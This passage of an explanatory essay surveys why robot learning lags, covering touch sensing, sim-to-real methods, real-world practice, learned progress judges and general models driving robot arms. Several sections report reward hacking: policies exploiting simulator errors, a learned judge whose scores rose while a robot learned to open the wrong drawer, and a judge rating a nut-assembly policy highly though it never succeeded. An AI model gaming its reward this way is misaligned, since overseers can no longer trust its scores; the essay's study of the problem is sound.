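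The pads also provide a small test of Brooks's claim about encoding. Each pad produced a grid of 32 by 16 readings, which the researchers treated as a grey picture. They fed it to the same network that processed the camera images, and that network was originally trained on photographs. Adding touch raised the success rate by up to 60 percentage points even though the encoding wasn't designed for touch, but lighting a match may well require a better encoding.

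Harder tasks remain difficult even with touch. Tang and colleagues tested a robot on four, including peeling an apple and plugging in a charger, with 20 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 34% with both force sensors in the arms and touch sensors in the fingertips, 23% without force sensing and 26% without touch sensing. It removed a complete ring of apple peel in 30% of attempts.

A robot may also benefit from touch during training and then work without it. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with touch sensors, then trained a second, using cameras but no touch, to reproduce the first policy's movements and some of its internal calculations. On four real tasks, an ordinary policy without touch succeeded 50% of the time, the policy with touch 76%, and the second policy 72.5%. When the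 camera images were half as bright, the ordinary policy succeeded 39% of the time and the second policy 66%. Brooks seems to be right that touch makes training data more valuable, but on these tasks the trained robot did almost as well without the sensors.

### How long robot hands last

Leaving out touch sensors would save money and upkeep. Holson describes them as more expensive, more delicate and much less developed than cameras. When Yang, Tangri and colleagues replaced the cheap pads at Toyota, the new pads gave different baseline readings.

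Fingers add complications. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot with a large two-fingered gripper on one arm and a hand capable of 22 separate movements on the other. The cables that moved the fingers needed constant adjustment and the hand was very hard to control, so he used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks. Simple hardware can be enough for paid work. Rivière and Denain report that Amazon's Vulcan arm, working in a fenced-off part of a warehouse, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%.

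There are few public figures on how long robot hands last. Jang (2021), in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, wrote that five-fingered hands could manage only a few hundred trials before they started to wear down or break. At that rate, training a policy that needs thousands of attempts would have worn out many hands. Jang gave this wear as a reason why researchers relied so heavily on simulators to train policies. Hands have probably improved since then.

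## Can simulation give robots cheap practice?

In a simulator, thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once and restart instantly, without damaging real hardware. If robots lag because practice is slow, skills that can be simulated well should have advanced quickly. Good simulation should help much less if the obstacle is the brain's evolved advantage or the quality of robot hands. Simulation also tests the view that robots lag because they lack recorded experience, since a policy that practises in a simulator may not need recordings.

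### From the simulator to the robot

Liu, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes, writes a simulator's result next to the real one:

In the simulator: xₜ₊₁ = f_sim(xₜ, uₜ, e)

On the robot: xₜ₊₁ = f_real(xₜ, uₜ)

Here x is the state (for example, the positions and speeds of a robot arm and a mug), u is the robot's action, and e is a list of settings such as weight, friction and motor delay. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulated and real results. AlphaGo Zero had no such gap because it trained under the same rules as a real game.

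Suppose a robot pushes a mug across a table and lets go when the mug is moving at half a metre a second. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 in the simulator, the mug slides another 4.2 cm. If the real table is smoother, with a coefficient of 0.2, the mug slides 6.4 cm, and a robot that relies on the first figure will reach for the handle in the wrong place. Measuring the table's friction and updating the simulator could fix this error. Changing the settings can't fix other errors, which arise because the simulator leaves out an effect, such as the way a soft surface deforms.

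Domain randomisation deals with uncertain settings by changing them at random from one simulated attempt to the next. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result across the whole range:

maximise over θ: E[J(π_θ; e)], with e drawn from p(e)

θ stands for the policy's weights, J for its average total reward under the settings e, and p(e) for the range of settings that the developer chose. If friction varies between 0.15 and 0.35, the policy can't count on the mug stopping in a particular place, so it may learn to keep hold of the mug or to look before reaching. The range has to include the real table. But if it is too wide, Liu warns, the policy may become overcautious or fail to learn at all, because different settings can require incompatible behaviour.

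Another method trains two policies. The first, called the teacher, receives information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction under each foot of a walking robot. The second, called the student, receives only what the real robot's sensors will measure, and learns to copy the teacher. The student can learn to recognise slippery ground from its last few sensor readings, because a leg moves differently when its foot slips.

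The teacher can also keep correcting the student, which is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy for mistakes that compound. The teacher's corrections take far less time than a human expert's.

### Walking, flying and ball games

Shi's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, which Liu's notes follow, uses a four-legged robot as its main example of this method. The teacher could use nearly everything the simulator calculated, including contacts and terrain, while the student had only a history of readings from the robot's joint and motion sensors.

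Researchers at ETH Zurich developed the method on ANYmal, the robot that Rudin and colleagues trained to walk in minutes. In a study published in 2022, they also gave the student a view of the terrain, and ANYmal hiked a 2.2-kilometre loop on a Swiss mountain in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for people. Robots in the DARPA challenge had been falling over in doorways seven years earlier.

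Flying simulates even more easily. One of Shi's examples is a policy that trained in 18 seconds on a 2020 laptop, and Swift, the drone that beat human champions, needed about 50 minutes. Swift's developers first trained it in an ordinary simulator and flew it on the real track. They measured where the flights differed from the simulator's predictions, then added a learned correction, Δ:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ f_sim(xₜ, uₜ, e) + Δ(xₜ, uₜ)

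Swift finished its training in the corrected simulator. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track, but Swift's fastest race beat their fastest by half a second. Swift lost ten of the 25 races, eight of them after hitting a gate or the other drone. Unlike the pilots, it had not learned to recover from a crash.

Training for humanoids has also improved quickly. *SuperMimic*, a 2026 project, trains a policy that controls a humanoid to reproduce a large collection of recorded movements. After three hours on one graphics processor, the policy scored higher than SONIC, an earlier system trained for seven days on 128 processors. The processors were of different types, so the comparison isn't exact. SONIC had failed on only 179 of the 129,514 movements, so the main gain was in reducing the computation needed for training. The new policy also ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

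At the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a humanoid from the Chinese company Galbot played tennis with a person and kept up three rallies of more than 20 exchanges each. 虎嗅网's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026) explains how LATENT, the system behind the robot's play, learned. Training started from fragments of human tennis, such as a forehand or a sideways step, and reinforcement learning in a simulator corrected and combined them. The developers varied the ball's bounce rather than trying to find its exact value, so that the ball kept between 71% and 79% of its speed after hitting a surface. They also varied the air resistance.

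Robots trained largely in simulation can play table tennis with people. In HITTER, a humanoid system from Berkeley, a hand-written physics model predicts the ball's path and a learned policy moves the body. Its longest rally with a person lasted 106 shots. Rallies are easier than matches, because the person may be trying to keep the ball in play. A Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people in 2024. It beat every beginner and lost every match against advanced players.

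Balls are well suited to simulation. Their flight follows a few well-known equations, and they touch the racket so briefly that simulating a range of possible bounces covers most of the uncertainty.

These successes fit the cheap-practice explanation. Drone racing gives little evidence about whether evolutionarily old skills are harder for robots, because people never evolved to fly drones, but walking is an ancient skill and robots learned it quickly once they could practise it in simulation. ANYmal and Swift learned without human demonstrations, but LATENT and SuperMimic used recorded human movement, so recordings can still help when robots can practise in simulation.

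### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

In 2018 OpenAI used the same approach to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested orientations, with about 100 years of simulated practice. In the simulator, the hand typically reached 50 orientations in a row, the most the test allowed. The real hand typically managed 13 before it dropped the block or got stuck. A policy trained without domain randomisation typically managed none on the real hand.

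Randomisation improved the hand's performance with the block, but the hand was still less skilled outside the simulator than in it. For its next project, solving a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI automated the randomisation. Training began with a single value for each physical property, such as the cube's weight. A program then widened a property's range whenever the policy did well at the edge of that range, for example with the heaviest cube so far.

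The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice. AlphaGo Zero's first training run, at an hour a game, comes to roughly 560 years of continuous play, so the hand had more than twenty times as much. In October 2019 OpenAI reported these results, from ten attempts at each level:

| Scramble | Turns of a face needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 15 | 60% |
| Hardest possible | 26 | 20% |

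The hand also had to flip the whole cube between some turns, which brought the hardest scramble to 43 movements. If every movement succeeds with the same probability p, then p⁴³ = 0.2 and p is about 0.96. The hand was therefore fairly reliable at each movement but usually failed somewhere in the sequence of 43.

Critics pointed out that a standard program solved the puzzle by working out which faces to turn, while the hand's learned policy carried out the turns. In the best results, sensors inside the cube also measured the angle of each face. These limits matter if anyone cites the project as a feat of reasoning, but handling the cube was the hard part, and the policy learned that entirely in simulation.

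OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said in 2021 that a shortage of data had held the research back, while other fields had plenty. The company said other work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, was progressing faster. It started hiring roboticists again a few years later.

Zaremba's reason is surprising, given that the team could generate thousands of years of practice. It counts against a simple version of the idea that AI advanced faster in games because practice was easier to generate. The team's simulator only approximated real physics, whereas a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one.

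### Why fingers are harder to simulate than feet

Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. When a hand picks something up, the points of contact keep changing, the materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of the surfaces. All of this is hard to measure. In his example, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

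In an example with invented but realistic numbers, two fingertips pinch a glass that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams), and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Each fingertip can support a weight equal to half the force it squeezes with, so both need to squeeze with at least 3 newtons. If the rubber pads push back with 5 newtons for every millimetre of compression, compressing each pad by 0.7 mm in simulation gives 3.5 newtons, and the glass stays put. If the real fingers compress each pad by 0.2 mm less, they squeeze with only 2.5 newtons, and the glass slips.

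A foot on the ground is less sensitive to small errors. The ground is usually firm, the robot's weight presses the foot onto it, and if the foot lands a few millimetres off, the robot can correct this at the next step. Backflips are easier still in this respect, because the robot spends much of the time in the air controlling only its own body, as Lichtenberg notes.

*Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes how a small error affected a policy that had learned in simulation to pick up and lift objects. When the real table was 6 mm higher than expected, the robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and made a safety stop in 53.3%. A gripper that could give way slightly raised the success rate to 63.3% and cut the safety stops to 16.7%.

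Both cases used the same policy, which had been trained with a rigid gripper. So better hardware can make up for some of a simulator's errors, which supports the people who blame robot hands for slow progress. Human fingertips are soft too, which probably makes many small mistakes harmless.

In *Ep#101*, a robotics research podcast episode from September 2026, Paxton (2026) still considered reinforcement learning a success for controlling humanoid bodies but not yet for handling objects, because object-handling tasks are hard to simulate accurately. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) is more optimistic. It describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Docca was writing for NVIDIA, which makes simulation software, but two research projects from 2026 give some support to this view.

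### The cost of setting up each task

Even with a perfect simulator, developers would still have to build each scene and decide how to score the robot's performance. For walking, Rudin and colleagues needed only one scoring formula. Shi describes rewards as relatively simple for locomotion and hard for dexterous manipulation. For example, a score for hammering a nail doesn't work for turning a screw, and the developer also needs a model of each tool.

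Part of this is ordinary software work that others can reuse. *From Simulation to Reality*, a Berkeley thesis, finds that missing or closed software holds projects back more often than the learning algorithms do. With a set of open tools, one training recipe worked on six robots within weeks. But tools for modelling a robot don't supply a model of every object it might pick up.

Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, found a way to avoid much of the work for tools. They trained one policy on thousands of made-up objects, each with a handle and a head built from simple blocks and cylinders. The policy's only job was to pick up the object and move it to a series of random positions and angles. The main part of the reward was

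r = max(d* − d, 0) + B, with the bonus B paid only when d < ε

Here d is the distance between the object's current position and angle and the target, measured at four points on the object, and d* is the smallest distance so far. If the policy brings a hammer from 5 cm away to 4 cm, it earns credit for 1 cm. Moving the hammer back and forth after that earns nothing more until the hammer gets closer than 4 cm. Once the object is within ε of the target, the policy earns the bonus and gets a new target.

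To use a real tool, the robot needs a video of a person using it. Software extracts the tool's path from the video, and the policy moves the tool along that path with its own grip and finger movements. In a test with a brush, a robot that directly copied the person's finger movements failed to pick up the brush, while the trained policy grasped it and turned it in the robot's hand.

Kedia and colleagues tested the policy in 120 attempts with 12 real tools, from markers to hammers, none of which had been used in its training. It did well with most of them but did worse with thin or heavy ones. The camera system lost track of the tool in 43.7% of the failures, the robot dropped the tool in 34.5%, and most of the rest were incomplete turns in the hand. Better vision could prevent many of these failures without any change to the simulated physics.

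The measure was lenient, though, because an attempt earned credit for each point on the path that the tool came within 2 cm of, even if the nail didn't go in or the ink didn't come off. The system also assumes that tools are rigid, so it cannot handle scissors.

A follow-up used two arms and stricter tests. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SimDuoReal*, counted an attempt as a success only if the robot completed the job:

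| Task | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scanning | The scanner read the code on a brush | 15 of 20 |
| Peg insertion | The peg reached a set depth | 15 of 20 |
| Cleaning | Two sweeps with a brush and dustpan | 16 of 20 |
| Cooking | Two stirring motions in a held pan | 15 of 20 |

One policy did all four tasks with objects it had never trained on. It learned to pass things from hand to hand without being programmed to. During training, the researchers put some targets out of reach of the hand holding the object, and counted a target as reached only when the other hand had taken it. The policy learned to turn a brush in one hand so that the other could take its handle. The researchers then trained the final policy using both a teacher's corrections and its own trial and error. In a simulated version of barcode scanning, it scored 85.0%, slightly above its teachers'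 84.3%.

The real robot succeeded at scanning in 15 of 20 attempts, which is not far below that 85%, although the objects differed and 20 attempts are few. OpenAI's hand had lost much more of its simulated skill. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the program that outperformed human operators at turning a ball in one hand had also trained in a simulator. These results are good evidence that simulated practice can produce finger skills that have been hard to teach through demonstrations.

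But they cover only part of each job. In Yan and colleagues' real-world tests, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset moved virtual copies of the objects to show the robot where they should go. The robot worked out how to move its arms and fingers, but not what to do. It also needed an accurate 3D model of each object and three cameras to track it, and its targets can't specify how hard to press.

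### Copying real scenes into a simulator

Kyle Vedder, a robot-learning researcher, argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that simulation will be the last major step in making robot learning work. He bases his case on the history of language models. Learning to imitate text left them prone to state guesses confidently, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable.

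He argues that robot models are now in the imitation stage and have a similar problem with reliability. People can't correct a robot by hand on every new task until it is good enough, so it needs to practise. He proposes pretraining the robot on demonstrations, copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, letting it practise there, and then returning it to the real world. AlphaStar's training also began with imitation and then moved to practice.

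The comparison with language models is weakest on the accuracy of the score. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem makes almost no mistakes, whereas a simulator is always a little wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. DeepSeek stopped training against its neural judge early because of the same kind of exploitation. Randomising the simulator's settings gives some protection, because a trick that depends on one value for friction will fail with others. It doesn't help with effects the simulator leaves out, since they are missing from every version.

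Vedder's plan also depends on making the copies cheaply. Lorica points out in *I changed my mind about world models* (2026) that building a simulation that captures whatever determines a robot's success takes a lot of labour. Companies have begun to invest in automating this work. World Labs, which makes AI models of 3D scenes, took over the simulation company SceniX in July 2026. The aim, according to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), is to turn one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing.

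A test at Berkeley, Goldberg's university, is one of the better signs that AI can do this work. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) describes the test, in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a simulator and a video of a real robot doing the job. In under an hour, Astra built a simulation that reproduced the video, including how the sponge deformed. AI agents then wrote a control program and improved it in the simulation, and the real robot wiped the rod successfully.

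In one test the robot knocked the rod over because the program had misjudged the rod's weight. The researchers gave the AI a video of the failure, and it corrected the simulation and the program. A better setting can close this kind of gap between simulation and reality, but the robot had to knock over a real rod to reveal it. The same kind of mistake with a full glass would do more damage.

The control program came from a method that Goldberg helped develop (*GaP*, 2026). AI agents assemble the program from tested modules for tasks such as finding an object or planning a grasp, then try many versions in simulation and keep what works. Goldberg therefore now relies on simulation for handling objects, less than a year after calling it unreliable. His position is still consistent, because simulation here only helps to choose and adjust modules that already work. Vedder wants a neural network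 to become reliable through simulated practice.

Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's company, has used the Berkeley method to analyse data from its parcel-sorting robots and update their behaviour. 张 reports a gain of over 15,000 parcels per robot each year. Ambi's robots had earlier sorted about 100 million parcels in 22 robot-years, or 4.5 million a year each, so the gain is about 0.3%. That may be worth having in a business that runs all day, but it is a much smaller advance than teaching robots a new skill.

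Cloth would be much harder for both approaches. A sponge returns to roughly the same shape, whereas a shirt can crumple in many ways, and each fold changes which parts touch. The policies from Kedia and Yan and their colleagues describe an object by its position and angle, which is enough for a hammer but captures almost nothing about the shape of a crumpled shirt. To practise laundry as Vedder proposes, a robot would need a simulator that gets the folds and friction of many fabrics nearly right, and a way to recognise a garment's folds from its camera images.

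## Can robots practise and judge themselves in the real world?

A robot that practises on real shirts doesn't need an accurate simulation of cloth, but it faces problems that a Go program doesn't. Every attempt takes real time, and afterwards someone has to reset the scene. Grippers wear down. A bad movement can break the object or the robot, or hurt somebody nearby, so developers restrict what the robot may try. *WCM* (2026), which presents a method for training robots by trial and error, set limits on its robot arm to protect the motors. It also used training methods that can reuse old attempts, because new ones were risky and hard to collect. Finally, someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded.

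A simple sum gives the size of the problem. If an attempt takes a seconds, and resetting and checking take r seconds, a fleet makes

attempts per day = robots × hours × share of time working × 3,600 / (a + r)

Suppose 100 robots fold shirts for 16 hours a day and work 80% of that time. If each fold takes two minutes and each reset takes 30 seconds, they make 30,720 attempts a day. They would need 160 days to match the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days of training. Resets take up a fifth of each cycle, so one person could handle them for five robots at most, and the fleet would need 20 people on every shift. Folding twice as fast would increase daily attempts by only two-thirds, because the resets would take as long as before.

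### Google's grasping arms

Google researchers avoided most of these problems by choosing a task that robots could practise unattended. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time pick household and office objects out of metal bins. The arms made over 800,000 attempts in two months. People only switched the arms on and changed the objects.

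The robot first checked whether it had grasped something by the position of its fingers. If they had stopped more than a centimetre apart, they were holding an object. This test missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin, dropped whatever it was holding and took a second photograph. If the pictures differed, it had picked something up. The drop also reset the scene by returning the object to the bin, usually in a new position. The bins had sloping sides to stop objects getting wedged in the corners.

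A network learned from these attempts to estimate the probability that a given movement, followed by closing the gripper, would pick something up. To choose a movement, the program scored 64 random candidates, kept the best six, drew 64 new ones similar to those, and repeated this once. It did this two to five times a second, so the robot could correct itself on the way down. The first movements were completely random and succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the objects.

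The finished system failed in 20 of 100 attempts with unfamiliar objects, compared with 35 for a hand-designed system. More practice helped. In a harder test, emptying the bin, the robot failed in 47.5% of its first 30 attempts after training on about an eighth of the data and in 17.5% after training on all of it.

Two years later, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, applied reinforcement learning to the same task. Their network learned Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moved each estimate towards

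r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ (0.9) makes later rewards count for less. The robot received a reward of 1 for a successful grasp and −0.05 for each step before it. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of grasping a block that is jammed against its neighbours. If it pushes the block clear first, the next step is worth 0.9, so the push is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.76, and the robot should push. The real robots learned to separate toy blocks before grasping one, and to knock over a ketchup bottle that was easier to pick up lying down.

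| | 2016 system | QT-Opt, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 6 to 14 | 7 |
| Attempts | Over 800,000 | 580,000, then 28,000 more |
| Duration | Two months | Four months for the first 580,000 |
| Success with unfamiliar objects | 80% | 96% |

Without the last 28,000 attempts, the success rate was 87%. Adding them increased the data by less than 5% but removed over two-thirds of the failures. The robots made these attempts using the latest policy, which probably exposed the mistakes it was still making.

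Even in this simple task, random movements from QT-Opt's larger set of actions would have earned a reward too rarely for the robots to learn from them. A hand-written program that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time therefore collected the first data, and the learned policy took over once it succeeded 50% of the time.

Kalashnikov and colleagues report a total of about 800 robot-hours, or one attempt every five seconds per robot. That seems too fast for a grasp, a drop and two photographs. If each of the seven robots ran for 800 hours, each made one attempt every 35 seconds, which is still about four times as fast as the shirt-folding station in *ReCal-VLA*.

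The camera check was mostly accurate, but three of the 28 attempts it marked as failures in the final test had succeeded. Such errors did little harm because they withheld some rewards the robot had earned but didn't let it gain any by cheating.

Few household jobs are this easy to repeat and judge. A folded shirt has to be crumpled again before the robot can make another attempt, and two photographs can't show whether a coffee is good. The skill was also narrow. Levine and colleagues warned that their system had practised only on flat surfaces and was unlikely to work well on shelves.

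### How π*0.6 practises

For longer jobs, Physical Intelligence combined practice with human help. Sergey Levine, who led the 2016 grasping study, is one of the researchers behind the method, which the company calls Recap. It starts with a model that has already learned a job from demonstrations, then repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the job many times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover.
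2. A second network, called a value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until the job is done. It gives a very low value to situations that usually end in failure.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each of the robot's movements as good or bad.
4. The policy trains on every movement together with its label. When the robot goes back to work, the program gives it the "good" label as part of its instructions.

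The third step depends on a quantity called the advantage. If V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, the advantage of the movements over the next N steps is

A = V(later) − V(now) − N

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 1,000 steps. The robot gets a good grip on a sleeve, and 50 steps later the prediction is 900. The advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it had fumbled and the prediction were still 1,000, the advantage would be −50. A movement counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold set for the job, or if a human made it as a correction.

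This helps to find the real cause of a failure. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle and then can't fit it into the espresso machine. The final result shows only that the attempt failed, but a good value function should register the setback at the moment of the bad grasp.

On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company also ran three tests over two rounds of practice:

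| Job | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more completions per hour, over 90% success |
| Assemble boxes | 600 alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many completions per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The first test took 600 attempts on four robots, which is only about six hours' work for each robot at the pace of the *ReCal-VLA* station. Physical practice is therefore feasible when the robot starts from a good enough policy, which weakens the argument that robots are held back because they can't make millions of attempts.

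But the robots were improving at tasks they could already do. As Amin and colleagues acknowledge, the policy does little deliberate exploration, so it relies on chance variation in its movements and on human corrections to find new solutions. People also had to label the results and reset the scene.

Another drawback of practising with a fairly good policy is that the robot seldom gets into serious trouble, so it seldom learns how to get out of it. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a method that deliberately shifts objects or makes them slip, then records people correcting the situation. Recap's official code was not available, so the paper compares the method with an open-source copy of Recap. It concludes that the results do not show either method to be better overall.

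Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a way to speed up the most delicate part of a robot's job. A small network receives the large model's proposed movement, along with a summary of what that model has extracted from the camera images, and learns to adjust the movement. The network is small enough for a computer on the robot to update it hundreds of times a second. On four jobs, including driving a tiny screw and fastening a zip tie, the method made the most delicate part up to three times as fast.

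The robot got better at plugging in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of practice data. The session lasted two hours, seven-eighths of which went to resets and other overhead. Afterwards, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every demonstration people had given by steering it. Imitation alone would not be expected to achieve this, but it is less impressive than beating people who use their own hands.

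### Can a program judge the result?

If a program could watch any task and score it reliably, people would no longer have to label robots' attempts. In a blog post, Jesse Zhang and Abrar Anwar, robotics researchers at the University of Southern California, describe ReWiND, a program that learns to estimate a robot's progress from video. It trains on five demonstrations per task and a larger collection of robot recordings. Some of the training videos run partly backwards so that it learns to recognise lost progress. Zhang and Anwar report that an hour of real-world practice scored by ReWiND made robot policies five times as successful. They say that having to reset the scene between attempts is still an obvious problem.

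Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a more general judge, *Robometer*, on over a million recordings, most of them of robots and many showing failures. From a video and an instruction, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is finished. They also trained it on videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress score was zero. Policies trained or selected with Robometer's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that used the best alternative.

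A good average score can hide a serious weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested Robometer on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the drawer above was already partly open. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, that figure was 54%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the average:

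0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

The 0.91 is what the other two figures imply for the remaining failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The researchers then used Robometer's scores as the reward for practice in a simulator and tested the resulting policies on a real arm. For comparison, they trained other policies with a reward based on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Each row of the table covers 120 attempts on the real arm.

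| Reward used in practice | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

During practice with Robometer, the robot became more likely to open the wrong drawer than the right one, but a developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought the practice was working.

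Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that keeps a policy close to its starting point:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer 20% of the time, the wrong one 15% of the time and neither 65% of the time. The judge scores opening either drawer 0.8 and opening neither 0.2. With β = 0.5, the new probabilities are 37%, 27% and 36%. The robot opens the wrong drawer more often, even though the judge scores it no higher than the right one, because both score higher than opening neither.

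The researchers also used this explanation to correctly predict which of three arrangements would mislead the robot in a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube present. In that arrangement, practice raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. It did not raise the rate in the other two.

To fix this, they redrew the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. This worked well, as the last row of the table shows. Redrawing a scene is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every object, but it would take more work with video from a real kitchen.

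A second judge, RoboReward, also encouraged the robot to open the wrong drawer in simulation. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a general vision-language model scored a robot policy as it learned to assemble a nut. The policy received high scores but never completed the task.

The drawer test was designed to expose this weakness, and it started with poor policies. By the formula above, if a policy almost never reaches for the wrong object, practice has little of that behaviour to amplify. Starting with a strong policy therefore gives some protection. So does practising only briefly, as DeepSeek did with its neural judge.

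This qualifies the claim that folding a shirt is nearly as easy to check as a mathematics answer. Engineers can build a dependable check for one fixed job, as Google did for grasping. But the judges available in 2026 that are meant to handle any job in any room can't reliably assess a robot's work without human supervision, the way a proof checker can assess a mathematics model's.

### Data from robots at work

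Robots that already do paid work collect experience without separate practice sessions. Goldberg's two examples are Waymo's taxis and Ambi's package-sorting machines. Both work by themselves most of the time. Waymo's remote operators guide a car through unfamiliar situations, and workers help when one of Ambi's machines drops a package, which happens a few times an hour.

Ambi's robots sorted over 100 million packages in four years, collecting 22 years of data. If they collected those 22 years of data working round the clock, each robot handled about 520 packages an hour, and dropping five an hour would mean a 99% success rate. The robots have also made over three times as many attempts as the 29 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its longer training run. Physical robots can therefore practise on the scale seen in Go if customers pay for the attempts.

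For this reason, Goldberg advises using conventional engineering to get robots into narrow jobs first. The data from one job would improve the robot, and the company would then move on to a related skill. Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them, and Waymo used its data to help cars merge on highways. Goldberg has an interest in his company's approach, and his account of how Waymo combines engineering with learning is second-hand.

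One objection is that narrow jobs produce narrow data. Handling a hundred million packages doesn't teach a robot to handle buttons or wet towels, and driving teaches it to avoid touching things. Goldberg partly agrees. Thousands of factory robots work around the clock, but he thinks most of their data would be of little use because welding and spot-painting hardly vary. He would start with jobs where the task and surroundings stay the same but the objects vary.

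That only partly answers the objection, because Ma and colleagues' findings suggest that new tasks and places help more than extra hours of the same ones. AlphaGo Zero's practice was also narrow, but it only had to play Go. A household robot would need a long series of paid jobs, each similar enough to the last for the old data to help, and it is hard to see which jobs would lead from handling parcels to fastening shirt buttons.

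Companies could instead put a more general robot to work in the job they want it to learn, with people on call. The start-up Weave is already delivering its laundry robots to customers. Physical Intelligence found that including Weave's data in pretraining reduced repeated missed grasps per load of laundry by 42% and halved the number of times a person had to step in.

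## Can general-purpose models carry their skill over to robots?

A general-purpose model learns mainly from text, images and computer tasks, which are plentiful. If such a model can also control a robot, developers may need far fewer robot recordings than Goldberg's 100,000-year gap suggests. A model that can work out what to do with an object but can't do it must lack something other than general knowledge, such as practice, touch or the inherited skill at movement that human brains have.

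OpenAI is betting on the first possibility. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that, according to the company, its general models worked on robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs before a possible stock-market listing, so the decision is only weak evidence that it is right about robotics.

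### From RT-2 to Astra

Google made an early attempt to use a general-purpose model in robotics in 2022, with a system called SayCan. A language model split a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like finding a rag and going to the spill, and other software had to produce the movements. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the movements were the harder part.

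In 2023 Google's RT-2 combined the two jobs. Researchers took a model already trained on images and text and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. It turned a camera image and an instruction into numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. The largest version had 55 billion weights, needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. RT-2 could use what it had learned from the web, but it still needed about as many demonstrations as RT-1.

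OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, describing it in the announcement as a model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video of Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra made five attempts, adjusting its strokes after each one, and the last was surprisingly good. Other people soon connected Astra to their own robots without training it further.

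### How Astra moves a gripper

In a typical set-up, Astra receives a written task, images from three cameras and readings from the robot's joints, then writes short programs that move the robot (*Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, 2026). *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested another version, in which Astra chooses the next gripper positions itself. After the robot carries out one to five small steps, Astra looks at the new images and chooses again.

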